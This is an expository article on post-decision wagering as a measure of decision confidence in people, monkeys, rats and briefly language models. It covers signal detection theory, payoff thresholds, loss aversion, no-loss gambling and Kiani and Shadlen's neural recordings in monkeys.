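# Post-decision wagering: measuring confidence in animals, people and language models by what they stake on their own decisions

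## The choice, the bet on it, and the ways to offer the bet

Post-decision wagering measures how sure a subject is of a decision it has just made. The subject makes a choice that is either right or wrong, then decides how much to risk on it. Because subjects can bet without using words, psychologists and neuroscientists use the method with monkeys and rats as well as with people. In 2026 researchers began to adapt it to language models (AI systems that produce text) by letting the models withhold an answer.

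In a simple trial, a person might watch a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots drift together to the left or right and the rest move randomly, so the common direction is hard to see when few dots share it. The dots vanish and the person presses a key for "right". Before learning whether that was correct, the person picks a stake. The high stake wins two coins if the answer was correct and loses three if it was wrong. The low stake wins or loses one. If p is the chance of being correct, the high stake earns 5p − 3 coins on average and the low stake earns 2p − 1. The two are equal when p is two thirds, which is the betting threshold. Someone who understands these payoffs and cares only about the total should therefore choose the high stake when p is above the threshold and the low stake when it is below. Each bet then shows whether the person's own estimate of p was above or below the threshold.

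The judgement about the dots is the primary choice, and the decision about the stake is the second decision. The experimenter wants to measure confidence, which Sanders (2013), in *A computational framework for understanding decision confidence*, defines as an estimate of the probability that the decision maker is correct, given the evidence used to decide. Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*, describe it as a degree of belief, held before any feedback, that the decision is correct. Cortese (2021), in *Metacognitive resources for adaptive learning*, observes that research on animals has favoured this probabilistic sense, while research on people has also used broader psychological ones.

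The primary choice cannot show confidence by itself. A key-press for "right" looks the same whether the motion was obvious or the person guessed. Over hundreds of trials, an experimenter can measure a subject's accuracy at each level of difficulty, but confidence is about a single decision and may not match that accuracy. A person can state their confidence as a percentage, but a monkey can't, so the experimenter has to find some other behaviour that ought to change when confidence does.

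Quick decisions tend to be confident ones, so response time could substitute for a bet without adding a step to the trial, but the relation depends on who ends the trial. When the subject decides when to stop looking, long decisions are mostly hard ones, and confidence falls with time. When the experimenter fixes the viewing time, a longer look brings more evidence, and confidence should rise. Sanders also cites an experiment by Baranski and Petrusic on judging line lengths, in which telling people to hurry nearly removed the link between response time and confidence.

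Recording from the brain does not solve the problem either. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex*, the researchers estimated confidence from the activity of neurons in monkeys that had never learned to report it. They concede that the presence of this information does not imply that the monkey uses it. A second decision with something at stake connects the information to behaviour.

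### Noisy evidence and a criterion

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, gives the simplest account of where confidence could come from. On each trial, the subject reduces the dots to a single number, which represents how strongly the evidence favors rightward motion. Noise makes this number vary, so rightward motion produces a bell curve of values and leftward motion produces an overlapping bell curve with a lower mean. The subject sets a criterion and answers "right" whenever the number exceeds it.

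Call it a hit when the subject answers "right" to rightward motion, and a false alarm when the subject answers "right" to leftward motion. Sensitivity is then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A subject with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d' of about 2, meaning that the centres of the two curves lie two standard deviations apart. With 69% and 31%, d' is about 1. A subject who presses "right" too readily raises both rates together, and the subtraction cancels this out, so d' measures how well the subject tells the directions apart and leaves aside any preference for one key.

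Confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. The further a value is past the criterion, the less likely it is to have come from the other curve. When the curves have the same width, the two directions are equally common and the criterion sits midway between the curves, the natural logarithm of the odds of being correct equals this distance, in standard deviations, multiplied by d'. For a d' of 1, the chance of being correct is 50% when the evidence is right on the criterion, 73% when it is one standard deviation away and 88% when it is two away. The person with the coins, if their d' is 1, should bet high whenever the evidence is more than about 0.7 of a standard deviation from the criterion on either side. The second decision therefore adds two more criteria, one on each side of the original.

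The probability definition can also be used to check any supposed measure of confidence. Sanders derives from it that confidence should predict accuracy, even among trials with equally strong evidence. Stronger evidence should raise confidence when the choice is correct and, less obviously, lower it when the choice is wrong. As the overlapping curves show, when nearly all the dots move right, the evidence seldom falls to the left of the criterion, and when it does, it falls close to the criterion. Errors on the easiest trials should therefore come with the lowest confidence of all.

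The theory leaves out time. Fetsch and colleagues object that it cannot explain how long a decision takes, and that when a subject gathers evidence until there is enough, the elapsed time affects confidence. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, point out that in a theory without time, the choice and the confidence in it have to rest on the same evidence. In experiments the bet often comes later than the choice, so the two may rest on different evidence.

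### Five ways to offer the bet

Experimenters have given the second decision several forms, which differ in what they leave on record.

| Form of the second decision | Does the subject make a primary choice on every trial? | Does the experimenter see it on every trial? | Is the measure graded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining before the test | Not necessarily | No | No: accept or decline |
| Sure bet offered after the evidence has gone | Yes, if the subject cannot foresee the offer | No: it is missing whenever the subject takes the sure bet | No: take or refuse |
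| High or low stake after the choice | Yes | Yes | Two steps, or more if there are more stakes |
| Choice and stake in one movement | Yes | Yes | Two steps in the monkey task described below |
| Waiting time | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a reward that arrives cuts the wait short |

The oldest way to offer the bet is the opt-out task, in which the subject may decline the test, usually for a small certain reward. Some opt-out tasks give the subject an "uncertain" key alongside the two answers. Others ask, before the answers become available, whether the subject wants to take the test. These tasks are easy to teach and to interpret. A subject that opts out mostly on hard trials seems to know which trials are hard for it, but researchers have long disputed this inference because an animal could also learn to treat difficult stimuli as a third category with its own reward.

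Even if the dispute were settled, the missing choice would remain a problem. When the subject opts out, there is no answer to mark right or wrong, and subjects opt out when their confidence is lowest. Experimenters recover some of the missing information by withholding the sure bet on randomly selected trials. Suppose a monkey is correct on 70% of the trials without the sure bet. When the sure bet is offered, the monkey declines it 60% of the time and is correct on 80% of those trials. If the offer itself does not change how the monkey judges the dots, the choices it never reported would have been correct 55% of the time, since 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 55 = 70. But this average does not identify which of the unreported choices would have been wrong, so experimenters cannot relate the evidence on a given opt-out trial to the choice the monkey was about to make.

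Offering the sure bet (a small certain reward) later ensures that the animal makes a choice first. Kiani and Shadlen (2009) taught two monkeys a task in which the target for the sure bet appeared on a random half of trials, at least half a second after the dots had gone. The monkeys didn't know whether the sure bet would come, so they had to decide on the direction of the dots every time. When a monkey took the sure bet, the experimenter still couldn't see which direction it had decided on.

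When subjects bet after answering, the experimenter can record both the answer and the bet. Subjects also get more time to think, and people use it. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which people reported the direction of dots by moving a handle to one of two targets about 20 centimetres away. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand started to move. On some trials the hand set off towards one target but then swerved to the other, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The proposed explanation is that the brain was still processing evidence from the last moments of the display when the movement began. Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, extend this explanation from the choice to the confidence in it.

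How much this matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Evidence that arrives late is legitimate in a test of whether a subject can recognise its own mistakes. But Sanders's definition requires a measure of how good the evidence behind the primary choice was, and a late bet measures something else. It may sort correct choices from errors better than anything available at the moment of choice could have done. A researcher who compares such bets with brain activity from before the choice is therefore comparing two different things.

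One remedy is to ask people how certain they are before asking for their decision, as *A task-independent neural representation of subjective certainty in visual perception* did. This seems to solve only part of the problem, because a rating given before any answer could reflect how clear the picture looked rather than confidence in a particular answer. Asking for confidence can also disturb the choice itself. Sanders cites a study by Petrusic and Baranski in which people who knew they would have to report their confidence took longer to choose than people who only had to choose.

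Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch (2024), in *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, removed the gap between the choice and the bet. Their two monkeys saw four targets, one for each combination of left or right with a high or low bet, and chose one with a single eye movement whenever they were ready. A correct high bet earned more juice than a correct low bet. A wrong high bet added a delay of two to three seconds to the next trial, while a wrong low bet carried no extra penalty. Across 202,689 trials, the monkeys judged the direction of motion better when they bet high, even when the researchers allowed for chance variation in the motion. Their choices still followed the motion closely on low bets, so they were not using the low bet to opt out of judging direction.

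A choice among four targets need not involve a bet at all, and even if it does, the choice and the bet could still form one after the other before the eye moves. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch tested the second possibility. They found that motion both early and late in the display influenced the bet, and that largely the same motion influenced the choice. A model in which the choice and confidence form together fitted the data better than one in which confidence starts to form only after the choice. On a few trials, a quick second eye movement revised the choice or the bet, so some late processing apparently occurs even in this design.

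In the remaining form, the subject stakes time. After making its primary choice, it waits for a reward that comes only if the choice was correct. It cannot predict the delay and may give up at any moment. Kepecs and colleagues introduced this time wager with rats in 2008, and others have since used it with monkeys. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, the monkeys had to keep a hand on their chosen picture for 5.25 to 11.25 seconds, a requirement that varied between trials. Because a reward ends the wait, the experimenters withheld it on about a fifth of the correct trials until the monkey let go, so that they could measure how long it was willing to wait.

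Waiting time gives a much finer scale than two stakes do, but it is not a probability. Sanders notes that to convert it into one, a researcher must account for what the subject knows about the delays, what it loses by waiting and how imprecisely it judges time. The design also gives the subject several seconds to reconsider. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch count it among the tasks whose delay may encourage subjects to work out their confidence after the choice.

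### The argument for a continuous measure

Despite these drawbacks, Kepecs and Mainen (2012), in *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals*, judge post-decision wagers with a continuous measure to be the best metrics of confidence. They treat confidence as something a decision process can compute, so they argue that researchers should write a model that derives both the choice and the confidence from the evidence, then compare its predictions with the subject's behaviour. This comparison needs a choice and a confidence value from the same trial, which rules out opt-outs. Sanders, whose doctoral adviser was Kepecs, also relays their worry that an animal might opt out because it noticed that its attention had lapsed, without weighing the evidence.

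Their objection to the two-stake wager is different. A subject that bets high on every decision may have no usable sense of its own accuracy, or it may have worked out that betting high always pays. Two stakes with fixed payoffs make these cases hard to tell apart. A continuous scale of stakes, adjusted to each subject's performance, could separate them.

The case against opt-outs seems sound for anyone who wants to model single trials, but the case against binary bets is weaker. Although a high or low bet loses the gradation within a trial, researchers can recover much of it by pooling trials. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch, for example, could plot how the proportion of high bets rose with the strength of the motion. Waiting time, the continuous measure that works in animals, requires assumptions about how animals value their time that a plain stake avoids. Kepecs and Mainen think behaviour reveals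 only a limited amount about mechanism and want recordings from neurons alongside it, as in their own work on rats. They conclude from that work that confidence can arise from elementary neural computations available to a wide range of species.

Watson and colleagues let people respond "uncertain" in 1973, and Smith and colleagues gave the same option to a dolphin in 1995 and to monkeys in 1997. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey published their study of wagering in people in 2007. Recordings of confidence-related neurons followed in rats in 2008 and in monkeys in 2009, and the work on language models dates from 2026.

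## Setting the rewards and costs

Whichever way an experimenter offers the bet, its rewards and costs determine how confident a subject must be before betting high is worthwhile. Take the sure bet first. A monkey that refuses it earns R if its primary choice was correct and C if it was wrong, where C is zero or negative. A monkey that takes it earns S. If p is the chance that the choice was correct, refusing earns pR + (1 − p)C on average, which is more than S when

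p > (S − C)/(R − C)

The fraction on the right is the betting threshold.

Suppose a correct choice earns 10 drops of juice, an error earns nothing and the sure bet gives 6 drops. The monkey should gamble only if its probability of being correct is above a threshold of 6/10, or 0.6. Adding an error penalty as bad for the monkey as losing 5 drops raises the threshold to 11/15, or about 0.73, and a penalty equivalent to losing 10 drops raises it to 0.8. The penalty makes the gamble worse but doesn't change the sure bet, so the monkey should need more confidence to refuse the sure bet. When the penalty is a delay, as in Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's task, the experimenter has to find out how much juice the delay is worth to the animal before calculating the threshold.

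With two stakes, betting high has the higher expected return when the odds of being correct, p/(1 − p), are greater than the extra loss divided by the extra gain. In the coin game described earlier, the high stake wins one more coin than the low stake or loses two more. The odds must therefore be better than 2 to 1, so the threshold probability is again two thirds.

Lopsided payoffs can make the required odds very high. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, imagine a detection task that pays 10p for a correct answer, fines people 1p for missing a signal and fines them £1 for reporting one that isn't there. People should report a signal only if the odds that it is present are at least 10 to 1. People do become more cautious when errors carry larger penalties. Fleming and Dolan cite work by Higham on a scholastic aptitude test that let people leave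 questions blank. A larger penalty for wrong answers lowered scores because people became less willing to answer.

### The trouble with even money

In the simplest wager, a subject wins the stake if the primary choice was correct and loses the same amount if it was wrong. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey used even-money stakes like these in their study of awareness. The expected gain from staking an amount W is

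pW − (1 − p)W = (2p − 1)W

For any p above 0.5, the average gain grows with the stake W. Someone who is 51% sure gains 2 pence on average by staking £1 and 4 pence by staking £2, so they should stake £2. In a task with two possible answers, confidence seldom falls below 0.5, because a subject who thought the other answer likelier would normally have given it. The threshold for betting high is therefore at the bottom of the usual range of confidence, and a subject who wants to win as much as possible rarely has a reason to bet low.

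When the probability p of being correct is exactly 0.5, the expected gain is zero whatever the stake. A person who is guessing may as well bet high, so the size of the bet doesn't show whether they guessed. Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris objected in 2008 that always betting high earns the most and requires no awareness. Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, reply that betting high when aware and low when guessing earns just as much on average. That is true, but it doesn't make the measure reliable, because the payoffs then favour neither strategy.

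People don't seem to choose even-money stakes to maximise their winnings. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, cite an experiment by Shields and colleagues in which people staked one, two or three tokens on their answers. Answers were more accurate when people staked two tokens than when they staked one. Someone maximising tokens would have no reason to stake two, so these people were probably using the stakes as a rating scale, with each person deciding privately what a "two" meant.

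### Loss aversion

Schurger and Sher proposed in 2008 that people bet low because of loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) recounts their argument that a dislike of losing can explain why a person who is guessing would prefer the low stake, whereas expected winnings cannot. However, the same dislike also leads people to bet low when they are fairly confident.

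Suppose losses count s times as much as gains. An even-money stake of W is then worth pW − s(1 − p)W to the subject, and betting high is worthwhile only when

p > s/(1 + s)

If s is 1, the threshold is 0.5 as before, and if s is 2, it is 0.67. Fleming and Dolan estimated an average s of 2.74 in their experiment, which gives a threshold of 0.73. A person this loss-averse who is 70% sure of an answer should bet low. An experimenter who treats low bets as guesses will wrongly count that answer as a guess.

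Uneven payoffs do not remove the effect. In the coin game, counting losses double raises the threshold for a high bet from 0.67 to 0.8. For an ideal observer with a d' of 1, the share of trials with a high bet would then drop from 54% to 22%, even though the dots are just as easy to see.

It might seem that loss aversion should also make people more cautious as the stakes grow. By itself it does not. In the expression above, W multiplies both terms, so the threshold is the same for £1 as for £10. The amount matters only if the value of money also bends differently for gains and for losses. Economists often write the value of winning x as x to the power r, and the cost of losing x as s times x to the power t, with both powers below 1 so that each extra pound counts for less than the one before. For a high stake H and a low stake L, the odds needed to bet high are then

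s(Hᵗ − Lᵗ)/(Hʳ − Lʳ)

If r and t are equal, the brackets cancel and the odds are s. If t is larger than r, the odds rise with H because the cost of losing grows faster than the value of winning. With s at 2, r at 0.8, t at 0.9 and a low stake of 50p, the threshold is 0.69 when the high stake is £1 and 0.72 when it is £10.

Fleming and Dolan tested whether people behave this way. Thirteen people looked at heavily masked strings of four letters and judged whether each was a word. The researchers first found the display time at which each person judged 79% of the strings correctly, then showed strings for 100%, 80% or 50% of that time. After each judgement, the person bet either 50p or a higher stake at even money. The higher stake was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. Only one randomly chosen trial from each block counted towards payment, so the researchers could offer large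 stakes while still giving people a reason to take every trial seriously. Each person took part in two sessions on consecutive days.

As the high stake grew, people made fewer high bets on their correct choices, even with the longest displays. They were no worse at telling words from non-words, but their betting bias had shifted, making them less willing to bet high whether they were right or wrong. A researcher who measured awareness by the proportion of correct choices that received a high bet would have concluded that people became less aware of the words as the stake increased.

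A model with the loss-aversion constant s fitted the bets much better than one with curved values alone. Estimates of s ranged from 1.94 to 4.53 across the thirteen people. The researchers allowed only curves with t larger than r, so the model had to predict fewer high bets at higher stakes. But this restriction didn't affect how people bet, and they did make fewer high bets as the stakes rose. This is good evidence that the size of the stake matters, though the exact shape of the curves is less certain.

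Fleming and Dolan also looked at type 2 sensitivity, or how well the bets separate correct choices from errors. It should hardly depend on the stake, and if anything their model predicted a slight rise. With the shortest displays, however, it fell from 0.91 in the £1 blocks to 0.50 in the £10 blocks. This finding is less certain than the drop in high bets, because it was a trend at one of three display times and the overall test of whether the effect of the stake depended on visibility was not significant. Fleming and Dolan suggest that the prospect of large stakes interfered with people's monitoring of their own performance on hard trials, but acknowledge that such interference should have harmed the word judgements too.

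Experimenters could measure each person's loss aversion and correct the bets for it. On Fleming and Dolan's estimates, ignoring the curvature, the thresholds of their thirteen participants would range from 0.66 to 0.82, so each person would need a separate correction. Loss aversion is also not a fixed trait. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, found in samples totalling 17,720 people that it was weaker among those with more knowledge and experience of the matter at hand. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, changed it by altering the range of gains and losses shown in the experiment. A value of s measured with one set of gambles may therefore be wrong for the stakes in the main task, and the choice of stakes may alter s.

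### Betting against a random device

Dienes and Seth compared wagering with asking people how sure they are. In an artificial grammar learning task, 70 students memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules. The researchers then told them that there had been rules, but not what the rules were, and asked them to judge whether each of 60 new strings obeyed them, as half of the strings did. After each judgement, 40 students staked one or two sweets at even money, while the other 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree.

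The wagering group classified 65% of the strings correctly and the verbal group 67%. But the wagering group bet low 63% of the time, while the verbal group said "guess" only 46% of the time. Since the two groups had learned about as much, this difference probably reflects how they had to express their confidence. Wagering also didn't separate correct from incorrect answers any better than verbal reports did. High bets were 10.5 percentage points more accurate than low bets, and "sure" answers were 15.2 points more accurate than "guess" answers. The difference between these two gaps was not significant, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out an advantage for wagering of more than 2 points.

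The last 50 students to take part also said what they would pay for a one-in-ten chance of winning £10, and for the same chance of winning £100. Dienes and Seth treated lower offers as a sign of greater risk aversion. In the wagering group, the amount offered had a correlation of 0.52 with type 2 sensitivity, so the more risk-averse students appeared less aware of what they knew. The verbal group showed no significant correlation.

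A higher threshold alone does not explain this pattern. Someone who bets high only when very sure should be unusually accurate on those bets, yet the risk-averse students were less accurate on their high bets than other students. Dienes and Seth suggest that risk-averse people may be most anxious about a possible loss when they bet high. This result and the fall in sensitivity in Fleming and Dolan's £10 blocks hint that having money at risk can disturb how people judge their confidence as well as their willingness to act on it. Both samples were small, though, and the correlation comes from 30 students.

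Schurger and Sher had suggested letting people choose whether the outcome of a trial depended on the accuracy of their answer or on a coin flip. Dienes and Seth arrived at a similar design from philosophical work on subjective probability and called it no-loss gambling. After judging a string, the student shuffled two cards, one marked "SWEET" and the other "NO SWEET", and picked one without looking. The student then chose whether to bet on the judgement or on the card, winning one sweet if the bet succeeded and losing nothing if it failed.

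Attitudes to risk cancel out because both bets offer the same prize. Let the sweet be worth u to the student and no sweet be worth v. Betting on the judgement is worth pu + (1 − p)v, and betting on the card is worth 0.5u + 0.5v. As long as the student prefers the sweet to no sweet, the first is larger whenever p is above 0.5. Removing losses from an ordinary sure bet would not cancel out attitudes to risk, because certainty itself attracts a risk-averse subject. Suppose a subject must choose between 6 drops of juice for certain and a gamble on 10 drops or nothing. If the value of juice grows with the square root of the amount, the subject will gamble only when p is above 0.77, compared with 0.6 for a risk-neutral subject. The no-loss gamble avoids this problem because both of its options are uncertain.

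In Experiment 2, thirty more students classified 71% of the strings correctly. They bet on the card only 28% of the time, far less often than the earlier groups had given low responses. When they bet on their own judgements, 75% were correct, compared with 58% when they bet on the card. This 17-point gap was about as large as the one for verbal ratings and larger than the one for wagers, though the difference from wagers fell just short of significance. Dienes and Seth took the above-chance 58% as a sign that people had knowledge they were not aware of.

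Risk aversion had almost no correlation with the results of the no-loss gamble (0.04). Dienes and Seth report a confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.11 and conclude that they can rule out any appreciable influence. That interval looks too narrow, because the standard formula for a correlation of 0.04 in 30 people gives roughly −0.32 to 0.39. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate correlation. The algebra above is a better reason to trust the method.

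People might also lose track of how they felt about a judgement before they place the bet. Mealor and Dienes (2012), in *No-loss gambling shows the speed of the unconscious*, therefore had people give both answers with a single key-press while the string was still on the screen. Each of four keys combined "grammatical" or "not grammatical" with a bet on either that judgement or a 50:50 random process. People bet on the random process in 42% of trials. Their judgements were right in 60% of those trials and 73% of the rest. The earlier result therefore had not depended on the gap between judgement and bet.

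Ferraioli and colleagues use the mathematics of incentives to prove that even-money wagers measure awareness only in people who are rational, neutral towards risk and free of expectations about the next trial. More generally, they prove that no scheme can ensure that people do strictly best by truthfully reporting whether they are guessing or aware, whatever their attitude to risk. This second proof assumes that the payment depends only on the stimulus and the person's report, so it does not cover the no-loss gamble, where the payment also depends on the card.

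With the no-loss gamble, someone who is exactly 50% confident still has no reason to prefer either bet. Dienes and Seth therefore asked people to choose the card if they felt that the choice made no difference. An experimenter could also use a device that wins slightly more than half the time, so that a guesser has a reason to prefer it. People may also misunderstand random devices or enjoy backing their own judgement. Having the students shuffle and pick a card themselves partly guarded against the effect of that enjoyment, because both bets then involved an active choice.

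### Winning and losing streaks

Payoffs from earlier trials also affect bets. Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014), in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, had students predict red or black on a simulated roulette wheel for 90 spins, in three experiments with about 40 people each. In one experiment, the students bet between 10p and 90p on each prediction at even money. In the other two, they rated their confidence on a nine-point scale; one experiment paid 10p for each correct prediction, and the other deducted 10p for each wrong one.

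The odds that a student would bet more than their own average rose by about a third with each further loss in a losing streak. Confidence ratings were lower after a loss than after a win, and the length of the losing streak made no difference to them. Winning streaks had no reliable effect on either measure. If the students had bet more because they felt that a win was due, their confidence ratings should have risen too. Studer and colleagues conclude that the students were chasing their losses, since only a bet can win money back.

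The wheel gives no evidence about the next spin, so confidence should always have been 50%, and nothing stopped the bets from drifting. Streaks may matter less when a subject has good evidence to go on. Past outcomes also influenced bets in another way. After a long run of one colour, students tended to predict the other and bet more on it. Their confidence ratings also rose after long runs, so bets and confidence agreed in that respect, even though the confidence was mistaken.

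### Choosing the payoffs

The table gives the betting threshold under several schemes, first for a subject who weighs gains and losses equally and then for one who counts losses double.

| Scheme | Threshold, losses and gains equal | Threshold, losses count double |
|---|---|---|
| Even money, one or two coins | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Win 2 or lose 3 coins, against win or lose 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Sure 6, against 10 or nothing | 0.60 | 0.60, but higher if the subject dislikes risk |
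| Sure 6, against 10 or a loss of 5 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| No-loss gamble against one winning card in two | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No-loss gamble against two winning cards in three | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An experimenter should first set the threshold within the range of confidence that the subjects will have. The ideal observer with a d' of 1 bets high on 54% of trials when the threshold is two thirds, 22% when it is 0.8 and about 5% when it is 0.9. When high bets are this rare, any estimate of type 2 sensitivity will be poor. The experimenter can run a short pilot to check that both bets are common enough, and change the payoffs or the difficulty of the task if they are not.

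For people, the no-loss gamble is the safest default. Dienes and Seth think it could also work with children and animals, and they mention the possibility of using several cards. If two out of three cards win, the confidence threshold is two thirds, and varying the mix of cards between trials would show roughly how confident a person is. A researcher who doesn't need a bet may do as well with verbal ratings. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure awareness, describes a comparison by Sandberg and colleagues in which people identified masked images. Their accuracy was most closely related to their ratings of how clearly they had seen the image, then to their confidence ratings, and least closely to their wagers.

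If a study needs stakes that subjects can lose, they should be small and the same in every condition. Large sums have no proven advantage. Dienes and Seth note that accuracy differed between high and low bets by 8 points when Persaud and colleagues used real stakes of £1 and £2, and by about 11 points in their own study with sweets. Comparing how often patients and healthy people bet high is especially risky, because the two groups may differ in how much they mind losing.

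Ferraioli and colleagues give an example of payments for a graded scale, on which a person reports a probability x, from one half to 1, that their answer is correct. The person wins 1.5x² − x³ if the answer is correct and loses x³ if it is wrong. If the true probability is p, the expected payment is 1.5px² − x³, which is greatest when x equals p, so an honest report earns the most on average. A report of 0.5 wins 0.25 or loses 0.125, and a report of 0.9 wins about 0.49 or loses 0.73. The scheme assumes that the person is neutral towards risk. If the experimenter knows how much more heavily the person weighs losses than gains, multiplying the winnings by that factor restores the incentive to report honestly. Ferraioli and colleagues offer the scheme as theory and do not propose running it in a laboratory, where people might struggle to see why an honest report earns the most.

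Instructions can offset some loss aversion. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence at the Threshold*, the experimenters told people that they could bet high all the time but should avoid betting low all the time, and encouraged them to bet high even on a vague hunch. This should produce enough high bets to estimate type 2 sensitivity. But the overall number of high bets partly reflects the encouragement, so the experimenter can no longer treat it as the subject's own betting bias.

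To keep streaks from influencing the bets, an experimenter can withhold results until the end, as Dienes and Seth did, and pay for a few randomly chosen trials. Animals need rewards throughout the experiment, so the analysis of their bets should include the outcomes of recent trials. It also helps to change the payoffs partway through the study. If the threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.8 and the subject bets exactly as before, its bets do not depend on the payoffs as the formula assumes, and the experimenter cannot use the formula to infer confidence from them.

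## Sure bets and wagers in monkeys

Monkeys need thousands of trials to learn what each bet is worth, because experimenters can't explain the payoffs to them. The training is worthwhile because experimenters can record from single neurons while the monkey decides and bets. Kiani and Shadlen (2009) did this in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, using the late sure bet described earlier, and several later experiments reuse their task.

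A trial began when the monkey looked at a small spot between two targets, one for each direction of motion. A patch of dots then appeared for 100 to 900 milliseconds, with 0 to 51% of them moving together. After the dots disappeared, the monkey had to keep looking at the spot for another 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. On a random half of trials, a third target offering the sure bet appeared 500 to 750 milliseconds into this delay. When the spot disappeared, the monkey looked at the target it wanted. Choosing the correct direction earned a drink, choosing the wrong one led to a short time-out with no drink, and the sure bet always earned about 80% of the full drink.

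Because the sure target appeared late and unpredictably, the monkey had to judge the direction every time. The dots could vanish after a tenth of a second, so the monkey also had to use them from the start. The long delay separated neural activity during the decision from the activity that accompanies an eye movement. Trials without a sure target showed how accurate the monkey was at each level of difficulty when it couldn't decline.

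With 0.8 for the sure bet and 1 for a correct choice, the betting threshold is 0.8 if the only penalty for an error is the missed drink. The time-out raises the threshold; if it were as bad as losing a fifth of a drink, the threshold would be 1/1.2, or 0.83. Kiani and Shadlen adjusted the size of the sure reward so that each monkey would take it nearly half the time, which gave them plenty of both kinds of trial to compare. They were not aiming for a particular threshold. The ratio of the sure reward to the reward for a correct choice averaged 0.79 over 200 sessions.

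### Accuracy after refusing the sure bet

The monkeys took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. This result alone is open to the earlier objection that an animal can learn which stimuli are difficult.

When the monkeys were offered the sure bet and refused it, they judged the direction of motion more accurately than when it was not offered, at almost every motion strength and duration. A rule based on difficulty alone does not predict this, because it would improve overall accuracy by removing hard trials but could not separate likely errors from likely successes among trials of equal difficulty.

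The ideal observer with a d' of 1 is correct on 69% of trials. If it declines a random half of the trials, it is still correct on 69% of the rest. If it declines whenever the evidence is within 0.7 of a standard deviation of the criterion, it answers 54% of trials and gets about 78% of those right. To raise its accuracy at a fixed difficulty, the observer has to decide when to decline using something that varies from trial to trial.

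The monkeys could still have been responding to something in the display. The dots move randomly, so some displays contain clearer motion than others with the same nominal strength. In 114 sessions, Kiani and Shadlen therefore showed the same sequence of dots on half of the trials at each motion strength. Accuracy was again higher when the monkeys refused the sure bet, so they must have been responding partly to variation inside their own brains.

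### Neurons between two answers

Meanwhile, Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. Many neurons there become active when a monkey plans to look at a particular part of the scene. The researchers placed one direction target in the recorded neuron's part of the scene and the other on the opposite side.

Firing rose while the dots moved and stayed high during the delay if the monkey was going to choose the target in the neuron's area, and fell if it was going to choose the opposite target. On trials where the monkey later took the sure bet, average firing settled between these levels before the sure target appeared.

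An intermediate average firing rate before sure bets doesn't by itself show that the monkey was undecided. Suppose a neuron fires 40 times a second when the monkey has settled on one direction and 20 times when it has settled on the other. An even mixture of these trials would average 30, but the rate would vary more than in a set of trials that all centre on 30. The variance before sure bets was significantly smaller than a mixture would produce, so the monkey can't have been fully committed on all of these trials, though it may have been on some.

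On single trials, too, the further a neuron's firing was from its intermediate level, the less likely the monkey was to take the sure bet. The relation was weak, as expected from one neuron among many, but it remained after the researchers subtracted the average response to each motion strength and direction, and it also held for the identical displays.

Another 19 neurons covered the place where the sure target would appear. Their activity did not change significantly during the motion or the early delay, and it did not predict the bet until the sure target was visible. A monkey that had given up on the dots and was hoping for the sure target might have prepared to look there earlier. These recordings suggest that the monkeys judged the direction first, as the design intended.

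### Evidence and time

Kiani and Shadlen explain both the choices and the bets with an accumulation model. The evidence total starts at zero and drifts up for rightward motion or down for leftward motion, with random noise at every step. Stronger motion gives a steeper drift. The decision ends when the total reaches an upper or lower bound, or when the dots disappear, and the sign of the total determines the choice. The bound explains why longer viewing helps less and less. On displays lasting at least 400 milliseconds, chance fluctuations in the motion affected choices mainly during the first 400 milliseconds.

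Confidence depends on the total, v, and on the time taken to reach it, t. The log odds that rightward is correct are

log [ Σ p(v, t | right, c) p(c) / Σ p(v, t | left, c) p(c) ]

where the sums run over the possible motion strengths c. If there were only one strength, the same total would mean the same odds however long it took. Time matters because the monkey doesn't know how strong the motion is. Reaching a large total quickly suggests strong motion, which is a reliable guide, whereas reaching it slowly suggests weak motion and a lot of noise.

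Consider an example that ignores the bounds, in which strong and weak motion are equally common. Each tenth of a second adds an average of 1 unit of evidence when the motion is strong and 0.1 when it is weak, with a noise variance of 1. A total of 2 units in favour of "right" then gives an 82% chance of being correct if it took 0.2 seconds to accumulate, but only 62% if it took 0.8 seconds.

In the model, the monkey takes the sure bet when the log odds for its choice are below a fixed criterion. The model has only three adjustable numbers: how steeply motion strength affects the drift, the height of the bounds and the criterion. Kiani and Shadlen set them using accuracy on trials without the sure bet and the frequency of sure bets. The model then predicted accuracy on the trials where the monkeys refused the sure bet, accounting for 95% of the variance. This supports the model more strongly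 than a close fit to those data would have, because they weren't used to set the numbers.

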